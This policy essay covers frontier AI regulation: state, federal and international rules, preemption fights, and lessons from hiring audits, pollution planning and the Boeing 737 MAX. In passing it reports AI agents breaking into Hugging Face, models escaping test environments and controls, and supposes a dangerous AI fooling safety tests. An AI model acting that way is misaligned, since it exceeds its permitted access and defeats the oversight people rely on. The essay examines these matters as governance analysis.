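With shared standards, they would also agree on how to test the model and what result is too dangerous. A first step is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets out how an organisation should manage its AI but doesn't define how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A better standard could spread quickly without new laws, because New York and the other states require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. The AI Act likewise lets developers show compliance by following a European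 standard.

Mutual recognition goes further, since one jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. The three states have a limited, one-way form of this. Each can accept federal incident reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as those in its Act. Recognising audits across borders would save time for auditors, who are scarce. It would also let developers choose the most lenient auditor in any recognised jurisdiction, so regulators would first need to agree on what an auditor must see and do.

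Regulators could also share incident data. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, and from 2028 it will produce an annual report with anonymised figures. If California and the EU did the same in a common format, officials could notice when apparently minor escapes in different places had the same cause. So far, the European Commission has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how their incidents affected Europe.

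The most formal way for rules to converge is through a treaty that binds governments. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no tests for frontier models.

Of the major Asian countries, South Korea has the AI rules closest to those of the American states. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes similar safety duties at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. These duties include assessing and reducing risks and preparing for incidents. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

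Japan shares terms with other jurisdictions but imposes few duties. Its 2025 AI law has no penalties and relies mostly on companies to cooperate with official guidance. Japan has had more influence by leading the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.

The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators instead of a frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Other countries can adopt the institute's methods, so Britain could contribute a good deal to shared standards while itself placing few duties on developers.

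China's place in this convergence is less clear. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require many public-facing services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content. These duties are binding and often apply before launch, so they are stricter in form than California's, but they mostly concern a model's output and its influence on public opinion. China's official guidance does discuss weapons and loss of control, so regulators there and elsewhere share some terms for these risks but few legal requirements.

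### Do European rules become global?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that wants access to the European market can find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Other governments can also copy the rules.

There is some evidence that companies are spreading the EU's rules on frontier AI. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so it would make little sense to test it less carefully for users outside the EU. Anything a company learns about its model or fixes in it because of the code also benefits users elsewhere.

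The effect is weaker where a company can treat Europe separately. It can send a detailed model report to the AI Office and publish only a summary. It can release a product later in Europe, as Apple did in 2024 with several AI features, citing the EU's competition rules. Incident reports are also easy to separate by country, and unless governments share them, a report filed in Brussels doesn't help officials in Sacramento.

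Other governments have copied less of the EU's AI Act than the theory would suggest. The American states chose a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, left out harmful manipulation and set much smaller fines. CSIS traces their threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order has had more influence on compute thresholds than the AI Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its figure remains in three state laws and in South Korea.

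Companies shaped the content of the safety frameworks at least as much as European rules did. Several developers had written frameworks before any law required them, and CSIS finds that state bills mirroring industry practice passed while more demanding ones failed. California's vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown provision and duties for companies that rent out computing power, went further than anything EU negotiators had considered. European rules have not become the template for other countries' laws. At most, the evidence shows that they influence how global companies document and test their models.

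### The fight over preemption

Federal law could make the rules converge faster than any of these routes by replacing the state laws, but Congress has so far refused. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and supporters later withdrew a second attempt from the annual defence bill.

President Trump then tried to act alone, with an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The money at stake included part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. The order could put pressure on states but could not repeal their laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance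 Institute told a panel in May that the authority to do so ultimately lies with Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)).

Pressure can still weaken state laws. Lockestep1776 recounts that xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's broad AI law, which mainly covered consequential decisions such as hiring, and that the Justice Department joined the case. Three weeks later, Colorado replaced the law with a much weaker one. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause, since the law also had opponents within the state and legislators had already postponed it twice.

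Members of Congress proposed several kinds of preemption of state AI laws in 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. States could still regulate how people use them.

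The draft was stricter than the state laws in some respects. Large developers would have to undergo an independent audit every six months, twice as often as in Illinois, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could bring a $30 million fine, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that the draft would give developers 15 days to report incidents, five times as long as New York does. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and 203 state legislators from 42 states, almost half of them Republicans, signed a letter against it.

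The draft's authors then split it into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July with five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier. A commentary, L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), describes the bill as the strongest federal proposal so far. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In September, Obernolte was still hoping for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

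After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

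Trahan's version would let states set stricter rules than federal law, whereas the June draft would have barred them from doing so for AI development. If the federal deadline were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under Trahan's version but not under the June draft.

The new majority can't impose a floor by itself. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill. President Trump could also veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A compromise or no federal law seems more likely than either side's preferred version.

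### The push for a global pact

European Union leaders also saw an opportunity in the American elections and renewed their push for a global AI agreement in November 2026. They hoped that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make one easier to reach. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She pointed out that incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

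Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three European advocacy groups have asked EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board monitors risks and coordinates national regulators, but it cannot force a country to adopt its recommendations. If the AI board followed that model, governments could set it up much sooner than they could agree on a treaty, and it could begin by collecting incident reports.

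OpenAI favours a US-led forum. Under Sam Altman's proposal, the forum would set accepted standards, analyse risks and give participants access to the technology if they follow the rules. Access would give countries a strong reason to join, and the US government has shown that it can withhold access. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government barred people without US citizenship from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. But countries that join mainly to keep their access may resent the rules, and China, which develops its own capable models, would have less reason to join.

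The European and American proposals therefore differ mainly over who would lead. Both would also face the difficulty national regulators already have in checking what developers report. A global pact would require governments to let outsiders inspect companies they regard as strategic assets. An agreement to share incident reports would require much less of governments and would be a more realistic first step.

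### Convergence upward and downward

State frontier AI laws have not become weaker so far. New York went beyond California on deadlines, fines and rulemaking, and Illinois then added audits. Critics of state regulation fear that states will weaken their rules to compete for investment, and Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* predicts such a race to the bottom. One reason this hasn't happened may be that a developer can't escape these laws simply by moving its offices, because they can also apply to models it offers in the state.

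New York's law also shows why people can disagree about whether convergence makes rules stronger or weaker. The law was stronger than California's but much weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed, because it dropped the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. California's text gave Hochul an alternative that the industry could accept, and made the original bill look extreme. An early, moderate law can spread good rules to states that would otherwise have had none, but it can also hold back a state that was ready to do more.

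The case for uniform rules is stronger for developing models than for using them. Lockestep1776 observes that a company trains a frontier model once, in one place, and serves it everywhere, whereas the sale of a chatbot to a teenager in Utah is clearly for Utah to regulate. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute worries that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Lehane says conflicting laws would divert money that companies, especially small ones, could spend on safety.

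The burden is easy to exaggerate, though. Supporters of preemption often cite the roughly 1,200 AI bills that states were considering in 2026, but far fewer become law. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey that found states enacted only 276 AI-related laws between 2023 and 2025, of which 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Even fewer laws cover frontier AI, and they place most of their duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, which can afford to file a second incident report.

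State experiments are also more valuable while nobody knows which rules work. Other states will have good reason to require audits too if Illinois's uncover serious problems that California's disclosures missed, and they will have avoided the expense if the audits turn out to be just paperwork. Andy Jung of TechFreedom warns that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws keep accumulating, but if Congress acts early, it will choose a national rule before the first Illinois audit has taken place.

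States learn little from using different definitions of a frontier model or different forms for the same incident, and these differences add work. They could learn more by varying audits, deadlines and minimum safety standards, because the effects of these rules are uncertain and officials could compare them. A federal floor would set common terms while letting states require more. A three-year freeze on state rules passed in December 2026 would have prevented California from putting its proposed safety standards for training frontier models into force until the end of 2029.

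## Results of older compliance regimes

Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on safety, but some older regimes that use similar methods have a longer record. New York City requires outside audits of hiring software, several US states made factories write plans to cut pollution, and the US aviation regulator lets Boeing employees do some of its checking.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

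Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 per day.

Under Local Law 144, an auditor compares how often a hiring tool favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so the "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat anything lower as evidence of possible discrimination, though not proof. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies with it by publishing that figure, although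 other laws still ban discrimination. Publicity, informed job seekers and the fear of lawsuits were meant to push employers towards fairer tools.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

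The study can't show that the other 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have sent notices only to people who applied. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software, yet only one of them needs an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

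Their sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole city. But Gerchick and colleagues searched much more widely for over a year, and by November 2024 they had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

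Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, which is surprisingly few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors had said that many tools on the market fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, because a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures as evidence could cost more than the fine for one continuing violation, which is at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500).

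Even an honest audit can miss bias if applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84, and rejects another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 42 of 140 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that, because of such missing data, the true ratio could often be below 0.8 even when the reported ratio wasn't.

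### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few, partly because complaining was difficult. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

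The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as auditor independence and data quality. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department admitted it had little technical expertise, yet did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office.

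The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the quality of the review. The department took all 32 from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and couldn't have found one that had published nothing. The lists also show how useful outside groups can be, since the city had no central register of audits and relied on volunteers' work to find them.

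The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this was weak reassurance because it had hardly looked for any. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but, citing limited resources, declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints or to find out why it received so few complaints.

The department may have more capacity now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that the department has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its treatment of workers. That case concerned a different law, but it suggests that the department's earlier inactivity on hiring software was not inevitable.

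Of the four conditions for lower risk, coverage was poor because employers could largely decide whether the law applied to them, and detection was poor too. Nobody knows how many employers obeyed or whether the law reduced discrimination. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but that helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less biased.

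Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem because their scope depends on computing power and revenue, which a developer can't change by redescribing how it makes decisions. They also cover so few companies that one person could check all their websites in a day. But null compliance can still occur with incident reports. If California receives no report from a developer, the developer may have had no incident, missed one, or decided that its model was not "deceptive" enough to count.

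In another respect, the comparison is discouraging, because after two years New York still couldn't tell whether its law had reduced bias in hiring. Such bias is far easier to measure than catastrophic risk, since a large employer makes thousands of decisions a year and an auditor can count them.

### Factories that had to write plans

The best evidence that planning requirements can work comes from US state laws on toxic chemicals. Starting around 1990, 14 states required factories to review their production processes and write plans for using or releasing less of these chemicals. The laws did not limit releases or require specific equipment. In Massachusetts, for example, a factory had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out.

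Only some states adopted planning laws, so Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared the change in releases at plants subject to such a law with the change at plants elsewhere. The study covered about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Releases were falling across the country, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the laws' effect.

Plants with a planning requirement cut their reported releases by about 30% more than comparable plants without one. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The advantage lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

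A likely explanation is that planning made managers look for waste they had previously ignored. Managers who trace a factory's solvent use may find that a fifth of the solvent evaporates from an open tank, and a lid soon pays for itself. Once they have made the cheap improvements, another plan achieves less. This would explain both the early gain and why it later faded, although other states may also have caught up.

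A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also uses differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes. It found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases, and also attributed a significant effect to a 1990 federal pollution-prevention law. Neither study is an experiment, because states chose whether to pass these laws, and a state concerned about pollution may put pressure on its factories in other ways at the same time.

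Compulsion seems to have affected results. From the late 1980s the chemical industry's trade association ran a programme called Responsible Care. Coglianese and Nash describe it as having managers assess the risk of accidents, write emergency plans and train their staff. For years it had no outside checks and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had reduced their toxic releases more slowly than other chemical companies. Poor performers may have joined to improve their image, so the programme did not necessarily make any member's performance worse. But the finding is a warning for the White House accord, which also relies on companies to manage their own risks without penalties.

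### Can the pollution figures be trusted?

The factories reported their own releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and often estimated them instead of measuring them. A company that had just written a plan to cut pollution had a reason to choose a favourable estimate.

Reporting thresholds could also exaggerate improvements. A factory that used a chemical for a purpose such as cleaning generally had to report it only if it used more than 10,000 pounds a year. If its use fell from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its reported releases could drop to zero even though almost nothing had changed.

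Wright and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton that compared the inventory with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large cuts that companies reported, and statistical patterns in the figures for lead and nitric acid suggested that some companies weren't reporting accurately.

Better monitoring can raise reported pollution even when actual pollution falls. If inspectors start to check reports against measurements, a factory that used to understate its releases has to report more. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms* notes that reported releases may rise or fall when monitoring improves, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Similarly, a rise in reported AI incidents after a new law might mean that developers are noticing and admitting more of them, so a regulator should be slow to treat the rise as a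 failure.

These problems don't invalidate Bennear's result. Plants in states without planning laws used the same reporting system, so errors common to all plants would largely cancel out in the comparison. The result would be misleading only if planning laws made plants report less honestly or drop below the thresholds more often. That is possible, so the 30% figure is less certain than a measured reduction would be.

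An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how to get more honest reporting. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid the auditors from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

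Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from random assignment. Still, the result strongly supports letting state officials assign auditors to AI developers, an option raised in California's November recommendations. A state could also copy the repeated measurements by having a second team rerun a sample of the first auditor's tests.

### What planning can do for AI

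Coverage was good for the larger factories and the listed chemicals, but weak below the thresholds. Most plants seem to have planned seriously enough to make some changes, and the planning reduced pollution for several years. Detection was the weakest condition, because the states relied on the factories' own reports.

The closest match in AI is the safety framework, which also makes a company study its own hazards, so some of the benefit should carry over. A developer that has to write down who receives a security warning may discover that nobody does, and can fix that cheaply. But a factory saves money by wasting less solvent, whereas a developer usually loses money by delaying a model for more testing, so planning alone is less likely to produce expensive precautions in AI. The loss of benefit after six years may matter less in AI, because each new generation of models brings new hazards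 to find.

The larger difference is that Bennear could measure results. Thousands of factories released chemicals every year, so a 30% difference was detectable. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a planning law cuts this to 0.7%, the same proportional gain. A researcher would need to observe about 15,000 years with the law and 15,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. No one will ever measure the effect of SB 53 on catastrophes this way. Researchers will have to study more frequent events, such as models escaping from test environments, and assume that fewer of them means a lower risk of a catastrophe.

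### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators, like AI regulators, face rare but severe accidents. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees directly, but under a system it introduced in 2005, the manufacturer selects them and they report to company managers. Boeing had about 1,500 of them when it developed the 737 MAX, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw their work.

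The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) explains that the FAA amended the certificate of an existing design because the MAX was the 12th version of a plane from the 1960s. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

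Both crashes involved software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS automatically pushed it back down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds.

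Boeing had reason to doubt this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development without making sure that the FAA officials who decided on pilot training understood the change. Those officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

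Money and deadlines help explain these choices. Boeing was racing Airbus, and had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Describing MCAS as a significant new system would have made such training more likely. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents with delegated duties said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA's own staff also fell short. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the agency sometimes overruled its technical experts. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final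 Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

### Was delegation to blame?

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and not every inquiry was so critical. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegation was sound and had helped to make flying very safe. The FAA's acting head gave a practical reason for delegation in 2019, telling the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself.

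The safety record partly supports the panel. American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the MAX, and the FAA was delegating work throughout that period. But delegation works only if the people doing the delegated work tell the regulator what they know, and in this case their employer had strong reasons to want them to stay quiet. This is a stronger argument for changing whom they answer to than for abolishing delegation.

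Congress did roughly that in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects and give them agency advisers they can consult directly. Managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command, and the FAA must examine novel safety-critical features itself before it can delegate them. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. The plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

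These reforms didn't solve all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. The next month, experts the FAA had convened on Congress's orders reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and found that staff still had reason to fear retaliation. The FAA limited Boeing's production. It had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019, and it didn't let Boeing issue some of them again until September 2025.

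The certification rules mostly covered the 737 MAX, since they applied to flight controls. Boeing disobeyed them by withholding information, and this went undetected until people had died. The most troubling question is whether following the rules made the plane safe. The FAA and Boeing both maintained that the MAX had met the certification rules, and the committee's staff replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves needed repair. Illinois's audits share this weakness because they check a developer against its own framework.

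AI regulators start from a weaker position than the FAA did. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a sensor will fail, and after the 737 MAX crashes investigators used flight recorders to find the fault. Boeing could then change the software and test the repair. An AI developer whose model escapes its controls can read the model's records, but often can't identify the part of the model responsible or be sure that retraining has removed the problem. Developers can withdraw a model from their own servers within hours, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

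AI laws also delegate more to developers than aviation rules delegated to Boeing. Boeing needed the FAA's certificate before any airline could carry passengers on the MAX, but developers in California and the EU can release a model without anyone's approval.

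## The dispute over compliance as a safety strategy

People who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe still disagree about how much effort rules like California's deserve. Some want modest rules now as a basis for stricter ones, while others would rather campaign for a halt. Critics of regulation worry about what compliance costs and who can afford it. Some people would rely mainly on courts and insurers instead.

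### Start with light rules

State Senator Scott Wiener first tried a stronger law, SB 1047. It would have made companies liable for harm from their AI systems, according to Zeff's (2025) *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that Wiener promoted its successor, SB 53, as "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk". Lawmakers who don't know how developers test their models can't write good rules about testing, so it makes sense for the first law to get them that information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence.

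Encode AI, one of the law's sponsors, adds that SB 53 makes competition fairer by turning promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. Without a law, a company that spends money on keeping its promise is at a disadvantage against a rival that has quietly dropped the same one. Encode's Nathan Calvin called disclosure "a bare minimum, reasonable step" in TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*.

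SaferAI argues that the EU should use its powers early because early use forms habits. Chloé Touzet expects the first months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If they do, developers who get used to answering detailed questions now will find stricter supervision less of a shock, and officials will have learned what to ask.

The legal scholar Peter Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general but supports light laws against catastrophic risk. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, Salib (2025) observes that critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act complained of vague terms, overstretched regulators and burdens on small firms, and that these complaints apply to almost any law. He argues that anyone who rejects a decent bill should be able to describe a better one and give a reason to think Congress will pass it. In June 2025, he saw no prospect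 of Congress doing so. He also predicted that states would find it easier to copy a well-drafted law than to write conflicting ones. States did copy an existing law, but it was California's rather than the New York bill he was defending.

Light rules have led to stronger ones at least once. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. The legislators behind the three state laws have also kept asking for more. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged the leading developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. They did not see the pact as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster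 than "the current speed of government action", which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to build up the law step by step.

Climate policy offers a longer record. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of earlier policies leading to carbon pricing. This is encouraging, but their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), describes the sample as countries that eventually adopted a national carbon price. A sample chosen that way can show that successful countries began with easier policies, but not how many countries began with them and then stopped.

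*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, which draws on climate policy in California and Germany, suggests that some early policies lead to stricter ones because they build coalitions and reduce the cost of the next step. A subsidy for solar panels, for example, creates companies that profit from stricter climate rules. By this standard, Illinois's audit requirement is a better first step than a duty to publish a safety framework, because it creates a profession with an interest in more and better audits, while few people earn a living from reading frameworks.

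An early law can also limit how strict later laws are. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, who asked whether such laws would be a "springboard" or would lock in modest standards for the long term. The debate over the Illinois bill shows how lock-in could happen. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that the bill's audit requirement broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework. California's law did not require audits, so he could present the Illinois requirement as a departure from an agreed standard.

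### Put the effort into strong limits

Michael Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until its developers can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), he considers what weaker laws do for that goal. He concludes that weak regulations are good but strong ones are "a lot better", and that an advocate with time to spare should usually work on the strong ones.

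He thinks a weak law can help in several ways. It can reduce risk directly, though not by much. A mandatory test might catch a dangerous model, but an AI capable of killing everyone could probably fool the test. A weak law can also give governments the means to enforce a ban, since they can't stop a training run they don't know about. It can reveal a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to make governments act. Finally, it may make stricter laws seem more normal to politicians.

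Dickens judges individual policies by the same standard. Whistleblower protection takes almost no political capital but reduces risk only a little. He prefers export controls on AI chips because they slow development in other countries and ease the pressure to race, but he admits they do nothing about competition between American companies. He considers published safety frameworks only a minor win, since most frontier developers already have one and would drop it when it became inconvenient. Incident reporting "relies too much on luck", because there may be no incident or nobody may notice it in time.

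OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about five weeks after he published the essay. The intrusion supports his idea of warning shots. One of the YouTube creators who later joined a campaign to slow AI down cited the intrusion as his reason for signing. But the public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, so the incident is weaker evidence that reporting laws bring such incidents to light.

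Dickens thinks the main drawback of weak laws is the time advocates spend on them. He accepts that a statement of support takes little time, and he thinks backing SB 53 or the RAISE Act did not displace a stronger bill. He is mostly right about California, but New York's governor used SB 53's text to replace a stricter bill that the legislature had already passed. Praising a weaker bill while a stronger one could still become law may help the stronger bill's opponents.

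### How much time is left?

How much the lost time matters depends on when very capable AI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocacy group can run only one campaign. A campaign for a light law has a 50% chance of success. If passed, the light law would raise the chance of a strict law by ten percentage points, but only after four years. A direct campaign for the strict law would raise that chance by three points within a year.

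If dangerous AI is ten years away, the group should choose the light law, which adds five points on average (0.5 × 10). If dangerous AI is three years away, the light law would help too late, so the direct campaign is better. If the group doesn't know which is true, it should choose the light law only if it thinks the chance of having those four years is above 60% (3 ÷ 5).

The example leaves out any immediate effects of the light law, which matter more if timelines are short. A treaty between the United States and China might also take more than three years, in which case a light law's modest protection could be all that anyone gets. Salib calls four years "an eternity in the world of AI" and concludes that states should take the laws on offer. Dickens also fears that time is short but prefers to push for strong limits. They can both be right, because Salib compares a light law with no law,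 while Dickens compares two uses of an advocate's time.

### Do small steps lead to bigger ones?

The least certain number in the example is the ten percentage points that a light law adds to the chance of a strict one. Dickens could think of cases where strong regulation followed weak regulation and cases where it didn't. Even where it did, a change in public attitudes might have caused both the weak and the strong regulation.

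Dickens turned to psychology for more rigorous evidence. The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency for people who agree to a small request to become more likely to agree to a larger one. Dickens cites a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, and reads its evidence as mixed and sometimes opposite to the expected effect. He calls it the "least-unrigorous" research he knows of on the question.

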